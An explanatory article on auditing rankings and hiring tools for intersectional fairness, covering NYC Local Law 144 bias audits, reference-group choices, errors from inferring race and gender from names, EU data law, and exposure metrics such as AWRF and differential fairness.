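Intersectionality began as an account of how institutions treat people, but a table of 40 groups leaves the institutions out. This omission is central to a long-running criticism of fairness research that includes *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023), a critical review of how the field uses intersectionality. A table of GM's layoffs by race and sex would not have revealed that the company had earlier refused to hire Black women, and neither would splitting the groups further by age or education. There is also no natural point at which to stop splitting until each group is a single person. And measures such as differential fairness are symmetrical, so a shortfall among majority men counts the same as one among minority women, whatever the history.

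Foulds and colleagues would not accept that they have left power out. They present their definition as informed by the study of "interlocking systems of power and oppression", and they offer a variant that shows how a view about power can shape a measure. The variant counts only the bias that an algorithm adds to the inequality already in its data. They call it "slightly more politically conservative", since their main measure also counts inherited inequality against the algorithm. Himmelreich and colleagues concede more, agreeing that a commitment to intersectionality probably takes a broader set of actions than estimating the properties of models.

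The objection is sound against an auditor who crosses every column in a database and reports whatever disparities appear. It is weaker when the auditor starts from a known history of exclusion, because the auditor has then used an analysis of power to choose the groups. Critics also need the counts. Moore lost partly because the court thought her numbers were too small to prove anything, and it would have demanded figures to support an account of her employer's practices too.

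### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has written some of these choices into law. Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated employment decision tool, such as software that screens or scores applicants, unless it has had a bias audit. The city enacted the law in 2021 and set enforcement to begin on July 5, 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *AEDT FAQ*. The law does not cover social feeds, but scoring candidates is similar to ranking items in a feed.

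*§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, part of the Rules of the City of New York, sets out the method. An independent auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the highest share of any group to get an impact ratio. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for every combination of the two. Two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories make 14 combined groups.

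This applies the every-combination procedure to a very short list of attributes. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) cites earlier research that found industry lobbying helped keep disability, pregnancy and age out of the law. The paper also notes that the law sets no minimum ratio and requires no action after a bad result.

In the rule's first worked example, with 2,571 applicants, women have a ratio of 0.979 and the lowest ratio for any racial or ethnic category is 0.84, so all of these categories pass the four-fifths rule. When sex is combined with race or ethnicity, Native American or Alaska Native women have a ratio of 0.789, which fails. However, the tool selected 7 of only 17 women in this group, and their ratio would have been 0.90 if it had selected 8.

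The auditor may also omit the impact ratio for these women, because the rule allows this for any category with less than 2% of the data. The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) records that the city added this provision after public comments. The published summary must still give the group's size, its selection rate and the reason for the omission, so a reader could calculate the missing ratio. In the example, the provision covers three of the 14 combined groups and one of the seven racial or ethnic categories.

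This provision is most likely to affect combined groups, because crossing two attributes makes every group smaller. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) give census figures for the city in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. People of two or more races make up a little over 3% of the population, but the women and the men in this category each make up less than 2%. If a tool's applicants mirrored the city, the auditor would have to report a ratio for the category as a whole but could omit the separate ratios for women and men. Of the 16 combinations in the census table, 8 fall below 2%.

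A percentage is a poor threshold for avoiding unreliable figures, since reliability depends mainly on the number of people. The rule's second worked example has 168 applicants, so 2% is fewer than four people. The auditor must therefore report a ratio for four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, but may omit the 32 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women in the first example. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so the ratio for a group of 1,900 could go unreported in a pool of 100,000 applicants. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose company sells audit software, want the city to abolish the provision. A minimum head count, with raw numbers reported for any group below it, would address the concern about unreliable figures with less harm to small groups.

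Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 in total. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or between combined groups, so audits under a law that covered only sex would have shown no ratio below 0.8. The 2% provision often removed the ratios for Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Alaska Native applicants.

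Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published audit reports and only 13 had published the required notices to applicants. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet these conditions.

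Enforcement has been weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) recounts that the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in December 2025. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the recommended changes. By November 2026 it had a new commissioner with a reputation for aggressive enforcement, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to review their automated hiring tools.

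### The choice of reference group

The size of a gap also depends on what the auditor compares each group with. Local Law 144 uses the best-off group. An auditor could also use the average for the whole population, everyone outside the group in question, or a fixed group such as majority men. In the cancellation example, these choices give the following ratios.

| Group | Mean impressions | Against best-off group | Against population average | Against everyone else | Against majority men |
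|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority women | 60.0 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Minority men | 113.3 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.16 | 1.19 |
| Majority women | 105.7 | 0.93 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| Majority men | 95.6 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Minority women come last in every column, but their shortfall ranges from 37% to 47%. Majority women are behind in one column and ahead in the other three.

Comparing each group with the best-off group makes gaps look larger as the groups get finer. The best-off combined group always does at least as well as the best-off broad group, because a broad group's rate is an average of the rates within it. The second worked example in the New York rule shows the effect. Among Native American or Alaska Native applicants, 62.5% of both the men and the women score above the median. Their ratio is 0.97 in the table by race, where the top rate is 64.2%, and 0.83 in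 the table of combined groups, where the top rate is 75%.

A very small group can set that top rate by luck. In the same example, 16 Hispanic men and the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men share the top rate of 75%. Three of those four score above the median. If the fourth had too, the top rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.75, below four-fifths.

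Some auditors have avoided this by choosing the reference group differently. Gerchick and colleagues found that 54% of the published audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the reference is always the most selected group. One audit appears to have taken its reference only from groups that made up more than 2% of the data. That is statistically sensible, but as a result readers cannot safely compare ratios from one audit to another.

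The population average is steadier, and it suits a search over many groups because it is the same for all of them. However, it includes the group being compared, which understates the group's difference from everyone else. If a group's share of the population is *s*, its difference from the average is (1 − *s*) times its difference from everyone else. The effect is small for minority women, who are 5% of the creators and are 40 impressions below the average and 42 below everyone else. It is larger for majority men, who are 45% of the creators and are 4.4 impressions below the average but 8.1 below everyone else.

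For a short list of groups, everyone else is usually the clearest reference, although it changes slightly from one group to the next. An auditor who wants to calculate an interaction needs a fixed reference, because the additive and multiplicative forecasts both start from one group. Majority men are the conventional choice because they are assumed to be advantaged. Here they are below average, which is why minority women look closest to parity in the last column. The New York audits also show how unreliable that assumption can be. Gerchick and colleagues found that, among the sets of results with a ratio below 0.8, 41% had a non-white group with a rate below four-fifths of a white group's. In the other 59%, the groups with the higher and lower rates both varied.

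## Finding out who belongs to each group

On the invented platform, the auditor already knew which creators were minority women. A real auditor usually starts with usernames, photographs and follower counts, and has to ask people which groups they belong to or guess. Asking is slow and many people do not answer, while guessing is quick but goes wrong most often for some of the groups that intersectional audits are meant to cover.

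The auditor also has to decide whether to record how people identify or how others perceive them. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, make this distinction for gender. If users scroll past posts by people they take for Black women, perceived race and gender cause the harm, even when the users are mistaken. Airbnb deliberately uses perceived demographics to look for discrimination by hosts, according to Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*. To measure how visible Black women are, whatever the reason, the auditor needs to know how people describe themselves.

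### Asking people

A platform can ask its members. LinkedIn does this through a programme called Self-ID, which Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) present in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* as a first step towards filling the gaps in the company's data. A form is easy to add, but answering is optional, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. If minority women with few followers see no point in answering, the remaining answers will make minority women look more visible than they are. The form also limits the answers people can give. The international chess federation makes players register as men or women, so its records can't be used to study non-binary players.

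An outsider can survey a sample of account holders instead. The auditor asks each person for their demographics and for permission to link them to the account, then joins the answers to the account's posts and followers. In *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) similarly surveyed academics who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals, and linked the answers of 19,924 scholars to their names in a publication database. Surveys take far more work than running names through software, and they still reach few people in small groups. A survey that reached a tenth of the 1,000 creators would include about five minority women. Linked surveys are often most useful for checking methods that take less work.

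### Guessing from names and addresses

Software such as Genderize.io infers gender by looking up a first name in a large collection of records and returning the gender more common for that name. The standard method for inferring race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines the racial make-up of people who share a person's surname with that of the area where that person lives.

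Suppose 20% of a country's population belongs to a minority, as do 40% of people with a certain surname and 50% of residents of a certain neighbourhood. For the minority, BISG multiplies the surname and neighbourhood shares and divides by the national share, which gives 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 1. For the majority, the same calculation gives 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.375. The probability that someone with this surname in this neighbourhood belongs to the minority is therefore 1 / (1 + 0.375), or about 73%. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each racial group.

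Many profiles give no address, which makes the method much weaker. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested several tools on about 18,000 North Carolina voters who had reported their race as white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Using surnames alone, a standard tool labelled 82% of Black voters as white and only 17% correctly. Adding each voter's census tract, a small local area, raised the share of Black voters it labelled correctly to 63%. Fixed cut-offs also introduce bias, because some groups have more distinctive names, which meet the cut-off more easily. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (2021) found that this inflates the share of white authors.

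Large language models can also label names. Pipal and colleagues spent about $28 to run roughly 40,000 names through each of two commercial models. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half of all voters and a quarter of Black voters, and 89% of its labels were correct. It appeared more accurate than pyethnicity, a conventional tool, because it left the other names unlabelled. When the researchers kept only the half of pyethnicity's labels with the highest confidence, 94% were correct.

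### Photographs and human labellers

Software, some of it publicly available, can guess race and gender from a profile photograph in one step. Ghosh and colleagues tested one such tool, DeepFace, on a set of labelled faces and found that it tended to label women as men and members of minorities as white. This method also leaves out anyone without a photograph.

Human labellers are a natural source of data on perceived identity because they can look at what other users see. Ghosh and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, about $12 an hour to label people's race from photographs. Three workers labelled each face, and the researchers dropped the 2% to 6% of people in each data set for whom no label received a majority. If each label takes ten seconds, labelling 3,000 photographs three times each takes 25 hours and costs $300.

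Labellers sometimes cannot determine a person's race even with a whole profile to study. A research assistant working for Pipal and colleagues looked up 300 authors cited in political science journals and could not determine the race of 63. A second coder checked a sample and agreed with the assistant on 97% of gender labels but only 87% of race labels.

### Where the errors fall

A tool with a low overall error rate can still be wrong often about a combined group. In the survey by Lockhart and colleagues, Genderize.io misgendered only 4.6% of scholars, but it misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men, and it got 43% of Chinese women wrong, compared with 13% of Chinese men. Part of the reason is that different Chinese names can have the same spelling in Roman letters. 张伟 is a man's name and 张薇 is a woman's, but both become Wei Zhang, and no tool can tell them apart from that spelling alone.

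If an auditor applied this tool to 100 Chinese women and 100 Chinese men, it would label 130 people as men, and a third of them would be women. If the errors were unrelated to visibility, the measured gender gap would be about half its true size. The auditor couldn't correct for these errors in the same way for other Asian scholars, since men made up slightly more than half of the Japanese scholars whom the tool misgendered. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* found that error rates from Western samples substantially understate the errors in multicultural data.

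Error rates for race were even higher. The best tool that Lockhart and colleagues tried misclassified more than half of Black scholars. They found no overall difference between men and women in race errors, but Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, did find one within particular groups. That study used a much larger population, more than 38 million registered voters in six Southern states that ask voters their race. The table shows the share of voters classified correctly by a version of BISG that also uses first names.

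| Self-reported race | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |

Much of the shortfall for Asian and Hispanic women comes from marriage. Most American women who marry men take their husband's surname, so a Hispanic woman who marries a white man often has a surname typical of white people. North Carolina's files also show women's earlier surnames. Dasanaike looked at Hispanic women who had changed their surname and now shared it with a partner of another race. The method classified 11% of them correctly by their current surname and 51% by their earlier one. For Asian women, the figures were 14% and 40%.

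Tools that offer only two genders misclassify every non-binary person. Dong and Wang argue that inferred gender can still give valid measurements of discrimination against women, but not of discrimination against transgender and non-binary people. They call all gender prediction illegitimate to some degree, because it takes away people's say over their own gender. They would allow it only where auditors have no other reasonable way to detect discrimination, and only for conclusions about groups, not individuals.

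### What the errors do to a gap

Take the dilution example again, where the 50 minority women average 60 impressions and the 350 majority women average 100. Suppose the auditor knows everyone's gender but infers ethnicity from names. The tool labels 20% of the minority women as majority and 5% of the majority women as minority. (Five per cent of 350 is 17.5, which stands here for an average over many such audits.)

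| Label | Actual minority women | Actual majority women | Impressions | Measured mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Minority" | 40 | 17.5 | 4,150 | 72.2 |
| "Majority" | 10 | 332.5 | 33,850 | 98.8 |

The measured gap is 26.7 impressions, a third smaller than the true gap of 40. Most of the shrinkage comes from the lower of the two error rates. Only 5% of majority women are mislabeled, but majority women outnumber minority women seven to one, so the mislabeled ones make up 30% of the women labeled "minority". The problem is worse for smaller groups: with the same error rates but only 10 minority women, the measured mean for the "minority" label would be about 87.

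More data of the same kind will not remove the bias that wrong labels cause. The derivation in *ℓBISG* (2026) shows that the estimate approaches the average for people with the label, not the average for people in the group. With two groups and labeling errors unrelated to visibility, the estimated gap between the groups is smaller than the true gap. In more complicated cases it can be larger, and *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) cites evidence of bias in both directions.

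The errors can do more harm when a platform uses inferred labels to adjust its ranking. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with the re-ranking method that LinkedIn developed for its recruiter search. The method moves people up or down until each group's share of the top results roughly matches a target. They applied it to lists of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 equestrians, with groups defined by race and gender together. For each list, they compared the original order with a re-ranking based on self-reported gender and crowd-labelled race, and with re-rankings based on labels inferred from names or photographs.

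Among the chess players, every re-ranking with inferred labels was much less fair than the one with the better labels, and one was less fair than the original order. In that re-ranking, the tool had labelled 15 white men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as white. White and Asian men took places meant for Hispanic men, who ended up with less representation than before. A standard measure of ranking quality barely changed. An audit that used the same faulty labels would also have missed the problem, because by those labels the ranking was close to its targets. Ghosh and colleagues advise developers not to use inferred demographics in fair ranking algorithms unless the inferences are extremely accurate.

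### Correcting for the errors

An auditor who knows the tool's error rates can work back from the labelled totals to the true ones. Suppose a validation sample, in which creators report their own ethnicity, shows that the tool gives the minority label to 80% of minority women and 5% of majority women. The 4,150 impressions under that label should then be 80% of the minority women's total plus 5% of the majority women's. All 400 women together have 38,000 impressions, and 5% of that is 1,900. Subtracting 1,900 from 4,150 leaves 2,250, which is the remaining 75% of the minority women's total, so that total is 3,000. The same steps applied to the head counts give 50 minority women, so their average is again 60 impressions.

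The validation sample has to come from the platform under study, because error rates from one setting can easily be wrong in another. Lockhart and colleagues point out that women make up 56% of the American Sociological Association but 83% of its section on sex and gender and 33% of its section on mathematical sociology. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) advises against taking name-based results seriously unless self-reported data back them up. The sample must also include both people the tool labelled minority and people it labelled majority. The 10 minority women whom the tool missed are among more than 340 women labelled majority, and a random sample of 50 from that group would include only one or two of the 10.

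Another common remedy is to use probabilities instead of labels. A woman whose name is 70% likely to belong to a minority woman counts as 0.7 of a person in the minority average and 0.3 in the majority average. This corrects the size of the group, which in the example is 50 minority women rather than the 57.5 the labels gave. But it underestimates the gap even more than labels do, because each of the many majority women now counts a little towards the minority average. If the only information is which label the tool would give, the weighted averages are 77.5 for minority women and 97.5 for majority women, a gap half the true size.

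Pipal and colleagues found the same in real data. In their sample, 20% of white voters and 73% of Black voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 53 percentage points. Estimates based on labels understated the gap by 36% to 65%, depending on the tool, and estimates weighted by probabilities understated it by 58% to 81%.

BIRDiE, a newer method that McCartan and colleagues published in 2025, estimates race and the outcome together, and it came within 1 to 3 points of the true gap. The invented platform gives a rough idea of how this works. Women whose names suggest a 3% chance of being minority average 98.8 impressions, and those with a 70% chance average 72.2. A straight line through those two points reaches 60 at 100%, which is the true average for minority women.

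### When the error depends on visibility

These corrections assume that the minority women the tool misclassifies are about as visible as those it classifies correctly. There is good reason to doubt this on a platform. If users react to names, a majority-sounding name that causes the tool to misclassify a minority woman may also bring her more attention.

Suppose the 10 misread women average 100 impressions and the other 40 average 50. The true average for the group is still 60. The uncorrected figure is now 65, but the validation correction lowers it to 49, so the auditor would have been closer without it. If the misread women instead average 20 and the others 70, the correction gives 71 and understates the gap by about 30%.

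Dasanaike derives the size of this bias for averages weighted by probability, leaving aside people from other groups who receive the label by mistake:

bias = *m*(1 − *m*)(*a*ₒ − *a*ₘ) / (*m* *a*ₘ + (1 − *m*)*a*ₒ) × δ

Here *m* is the share of the group with misleading names, *a*ₘ is the average probability the tool gives those people of belonging to the group, *a*ₒ is the same average for the rest of the group, and δ is the average outcome of the rest minus that of the people with misleading names. In the first case above, *m* is 0.2 and δ is −50. If *a*ₘ is 0.1 and *a*ₒ is 0.9, the bias is −8.6, and the estimate is about 51 instead of 60. The bias is zero if no one in the group has a misleading name, if *a*ₘ equals *a*ₒ, or if people with misleading names have the same average outcome as the rest.

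Methods that infer race from surnames can misclassify women who take a partner's name. Among Asian women registered with one of the two main parties, 35% of those with a white partner were Democrats, compared with 52% of those with an Asian partner. BISG tends to count the women with white partners as white. BIRDiE therefore estimated the partisan gap between Asian women and Asian men at 9.4 points, when self-reported race gave 5.2. Dasanaike recovered some women's maiden names from their middle names and ignored the surnames that other women shared with a partner, which cut the error from 4.2 points to 1.2. But the same fix made the estimated gender gap in turnout among Black voters less accurate.

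Missing labels can bias results in the same way. Haiku tended to answer "Unknown" for older Black voters, and its labels made white voters appear 10.3 years older than Black voters on average, when the true difference was 4.3 years. Most of the excess came from people the model left unlabelled, so a correction based only on its labelling errors could not remove it.

Confidence intervals may not reveal that an estimate is wrong. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), Dasanaike drew 500 sets of racial labels from a classifier's probabilities and combined the results into intervals. These contained the true racial gap in 5 of 12 comparisons on geographic outcomes and in none of the 6 on party registration. A better check is to record visibility as well as identity in the validation sample, then compare the visibility of women the tool classified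 correctly with that of women it misclassified. For a group of 50, that comparison will be imprecise. An auditor should also report how much the result changes across methods, though several methods can agree and still be wrong.

### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats racial or ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation as special categories of data. Organisations may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Gender is not on the list, so it is legally easier to compare women with men than to compare Black women with other groups, which requires data on race.

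The EU's AI Act added an exception for detecting and correcting bias. At first it covered only providers (in essence, developers) of high-risk systems, which include recruitment software but not ordinary social feeds. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended it to providers of other AI systems and models, and to deployers, the organisations that use them. Under Article 4a of the amended Act, a company that runs a feed can now rely on the exception, but only "exceptionally and where strictly necessary". The European Commission had wanted to drop the word "strictly", but legislators put it back, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

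The safeguards from the original exception still apply. The company may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job. It may not give other parties access, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. An academic auditor who neither develops nor uses the system is not covered and needs another legal ground, such as consent or a rule on scientific research. More changes may follow. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported that a broader proposal on data and privacy was still going through the EU's legislative process in July 2026.

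A different law, the Digital Services Act, governs access to the platforms' own data. Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(12) covers data that is already publicly accessible on the platform, and Article 40(4) covers internal data for researchers vetted by a national regulator. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect on October 29, 2025, sets out the detailed procedures. Requests can cover how recommendation algorithms operate, according to Agence Europe's *qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025), and the platforms concerned include LinkedIn, TikTok and X.

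The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. Under the Act, those risks include harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, so a visibility audit can qualify. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that oversees many of the largest platforms, adds in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* that the data must be limited in scope, and necessary and proportionate to the research.

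Article 40 does not require a platform to collect new data, and a platform can ask the regulator to amend a request for data it does not have. Researchers could therefore get a full record of whose posts a feed showed and still not know which creators were Black women. They would have to add that information themselves, by survey or inference, and find a legal basis for holding it.

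## Measuring the exposure each group receives

After identifying which creators are minority women, an auditor still has to measure how much exposure they get. On the invented platform, the auditor counted impressions. Outsiders rarely see a platform's logs, so they usually estimate exposure from positions in the rankings and feeds they can collect.

### From positions to group averages

The auditor first gives each position a weight. A common choice is 1/log₂(1 + rank), which gives 1 to first place, 0.63 to second, 0.5 to third and 0.29 to tenth. A person's exposure is the sum of their weights over all the rankings collected, and a group's exposure is the average for its members:

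E(*i*) = sum of *w*(rank of *i*) over all rankings

Ē(*g*) = sum of E(*i*) over the members of *g*, divided by the number of members

Someone who comes third in one recruiter's results and tenth in another's has a total exposure of 0.79. A group's average has to include members who never appear, with an exposure of zero. If a feed shows only 10 of the 50 minority women, dividing their total exposure by 10 instead of 50 makes the group's average five times what it should be.

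Suppose a job site shows a recruiter ten candidates, placed as follows.

| Group | Positions | Total exposure | Mean exposure | Share of exposure | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority women | 9, 10 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 13.0% | 20% |
| Minority men | 2, 3 | 1.13 | 0.57 | 24.9% | 20% |
| Majority women | 1, 6, 7 | 1.69 | 0.56 | 37.2% | 30% |
| Majority men | 4, 5, 8 | 1.13 | 0.38 | 24.9% | 30% |

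Women make up half the candidates and receive 50.2% of the exposure. Minority candidates make up 40% of the candidates and receive 37.9% of the exposure, and their mean exposure is 91% of the majority's. Both comparisons easily pass the four-fifths rule. Yet minority women hold the last two places, and their mean exposure is about half that of minority men.

A single ranking is weak evidence of inequality between groups, because someone has to be ranked last. If a second recruiter saw the same ten candidates in reverse order, minority women would have an average exposure of 0.56 over the two lists, more than any other group. Auditors therefore need rankings from many users and searches before they compare groups.

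### Weights and cut-offs

The weights are a guess about how people read a list. The next table applies four different guesses to the same ten candidates.

| Weights | Minority women (20% of candidates) | Women (50%) | Minority candidates (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/log₂(1 + rank) | 13.0% | 50.2% | 37.9% |
| The same, with first and second place equal | 11.7% | 44.9% | 42.8% |
| Halving with each place | 0.3% | 52.7% | 37.8% |
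| 1/log₂(1 + rank), top five only | 0% | 33.9% | 38.4% |

The second row uses the weights from the Fair Ranking tracks at TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems run by the US standards agency NIST. *Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) gives first and second place a weight of 1 each and shifts the remaining weights down by one position. Women's share of exposure falls by five percentage points because the man in second place now gets as much weight as the woman in first.

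In the third row, attention halves with each step down the list. Women and minority candidates still get roughly their share of exposure, while minority women get almost none. Steep weights like these may be closer to real behaviour on a short list. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) cites evidence that attention drops sharply after the first few results. Logarithmic weights fall more slowly. Under the TREC weights, the top ten items in a list of 500 together get only about 7% of the exposure. That might describe how a volunteer works through a long to-do list, which is the situation TREC had in mind, but it is a poor description of someone scrolling on a phone.

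The last row ignores everything below fifth place, so minority women receive no exposure, and the comparison by gender fails as well. Some measures use a cut-off without weights. Skew at *k*, for example, is a group's share of the top *k* places divided by its share of the population. For minority women it is 0 at *k* = 5 and 1, or exact parity, at *k* = 10. An auditor should fix the cut-off in advance, perhaps at the number of results that fit on the first screen, and also report the measure at other cut-offs.

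### Targets and the dispute over merit

Whether 13% of the exposure is too little depends on the target. If the target is population share, minority women should receive 20%. The auditor could instead use their share of the candidates relevant to the search, or a share proportional to each candidate's merit.

In the TREC tracks on Wikipedia, systems ranked articles for volunteer editors to improve, and the organisers wanted articles about different regions and genders to get a fair chance of attention. They set each group's target exposure at the midpoint between its share of the relevant articles and an outside standard, which was world population for regions and equality for gender. If women were the subjects of 20% of the relevant biographies, the target would be 35%. Ekstrand and colleagues explain that matching the existing mix of relevant articles would reward systems for reproducing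 Wikipedia's biases, while equal exposure for every group would ignore real differences in what is relevant to a topic. Nobody knows what the mix would be if neither Wikipedia nor society were biased. The midpoint is a reasonable compromise, but nothing in the data favours it over weighting the two 30 to 70.

Combined groups need their own targets. The outside half of the TREC target multiplies a region's share of world population by an equal share for each gender, which works because men and women are spread fairly evenly across the world's regions. On the invented platform, gender and ethnicity are not independent, so the same method would give minority women a target of 8%, although they are 5% of creators.

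Merit is the most contested target. A recruiter looking for a nurse does not want to see accountants, and a target that ignores relevance would penalise a site for leaving them out. But auditors usually measure merit by the platform's own relevance scores, which may be biased. Suppose all ten candidates are equally suitable and deserve a score of 0.6, but the site gives each minority woman 0.39. A target proportional to the scores would then give minority women 14.0% of the exposure. They receive 13.0%, so an auditor would find a shortfall of only one percentage point.

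This kind of audit can detect when a site ranks minority women lower than their scores justify, but it cannot show that the scores are sound. To check the scores, the auditor needs a judgement of relevance from outside the system. For the 2021 TREC Fair Ranking Track, NIST's assessors read articles and judged their relevance. The 2022 track instead used lists of articles that Wikipedia's volunteer projects had already tagged, and Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, in *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (2023), are certain that almost all of those lists are incomplete. Where no independent judgement exists, the auditor can report both the gap against population share and the gap against the platform's scores. In the example these gaps are 7 points and 1 point, and the site would have to justify the 6-point difference by showing that its scores are sound.

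### Attention-weighted rank fairness

With many combined groups, auditors often want a single number. The TREC tracks use attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF), which Sapiezynski and colleagues devised and which researchers still use to compare search systems, as in *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026). Let *d*(*g*) be a group's share of exposure, *t*(*g*) its target share and *m*(*g*) the midpoint between the two. Then

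AWRF = 1 − JS(*d*, *t*)

JS(*d*, *t*) = ½ Σ *d*(*g*) log₂[*d*(*g*)/*m*(*g*)] + ½ Σ *t*(*g*) log₂[*t*(*g*)/*m*(*g*)]

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. A score of 1 means that every group gets exactly its target. To extend the measure to combined groups, the auditor lists the share of each one instead of the shares for a single attribute.

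With population shares as the target, the ten-candidate ranking scores 1.000 for gender, 1.000 for ethnicity and 0.988 for the four combined groups. The combined score reflects the problem, but 0.988 would alarm few readers. If the site removed minority women completely and divided their exposure among the other groups in proportion to their targets, the score would still be 0.89. For a group with a target of 5%, like the minority women on the invented platform, it would be 0.975. The 13 entries in the main task of the 2021 track scored between 0.62 and 0.83, so the complete disappearance of such a group would be hard to notice among the ordinary differences between systems. AWRF has the same weakness as Kearns and colleagues' size-weighted condition, because a small group has little effect on either.

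### Worst-case ratio and differential fairness

Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan avoid this by looking only at the extremes. Their attention ratio divides the lowest mean exposure of any combined group by the highest:

AR = min Ē(*g*) / max Ē(*g*)

For the ten candidates, the ratio is 0.295/0.565 = 0.52. As with differential fairness, every group counts equally regardless of size, and chance can make the result look worse than it is when groups are very small.

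The same minimum-over-maximum ratio works for any measure, but it can change greatly depending on whether the auditor counts the good outcome or the bad one. Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan tested a model that predicts who will pass the American bar exam. It wrongly predicted failure for 0.6% of women who passed and 1.7% of men who passed, which looks like an advantage for women, but the rate for Black women was 3.9%. The rate was highest for Black men, at 6.5%, and lowest for Asian women, at 0.24%, so the worst-case ratio was 0.24/6.5, or 0.04. If they had counted correct predictions for the same people, the ratio would have been 93.5/99.8, or 0.94.

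Foulds and colleagues' differential fairness deals with this by covering every outcome. For each outcome, the ratio between any two combined groups' chances must lie between e^−ε and e^ε, and the score is the smallest ε that satisfies this condition for all outcomes. For a single outcome, ε is the negative logarithm of the worst-case ratio. If an auditor treats the position weights as the probability that the recruiter looks at a candidate, the ten-candidate ranking has an ε of −ln 0.52 = 0.65. For the bar exam errors, ε would be 3.3, because the definition covers failures as well as successes and the larger disparity determines the score.

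This definition concerns the probability of an event, so the auditor must first turn ranking positions into an event, such as "appears in the top five". Both minority men appear in the top five and neither minority woman does, so the ratio of the women's probability to the men's is zero and ε is infinite. Foulds and colleagues add imaginary people to each group. If the auditor adds one success and one failure per group, for example, ε falls to ln 3, or about 1.1. But half the members of a two-person group are then imaginary, and the result depends heavily on how many the auditor adds.

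### The stochastic difference

Averages can also mislead when a few accounts get most of the attention. In the ten-candidate ranking, the woman in first place accounts for 44% of all the exposure that women receive. The measure that Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues use for networks is much less sensitive to such stars. It compares a random member of one group with a random member of another:

δ(R, S) = P(member of R has more) − P(member of R has less)

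This measure has been applied to in-degree, but it works equally well for exposure or rank. It ranges from −1 to +1, and 0 means neither group has the advantage. A companion measure compares each group with everyone outside it.

Among the ten candidates, a random woman outranks a random man 28% of the time and ranks below him 72% of the time, so δ is −0.44. Yet the mean exposures of women and men are almost identical. For minority women compared with everyone else, δ is −1, the lowest possible value, because everyone else ranks above them.

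A single-attribute δ is a weighted average of the differences between combined groups, with weights that depend on the groups' sizes. Here, comparing women with men combines four comparisons: minority women with minority men (−1), minority women with majority men (−1), majority women with minority men (−0.33) and majority women with majority men (+0.11). Comparisons with opposite signs can cancel, as they can in averages, so using the stochastic difference doesn't remove the need to examine combined groups. Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that combined groups should be the basic unit of analysis, because single-attribute results can be derived from combined ones but generally not the reverse.

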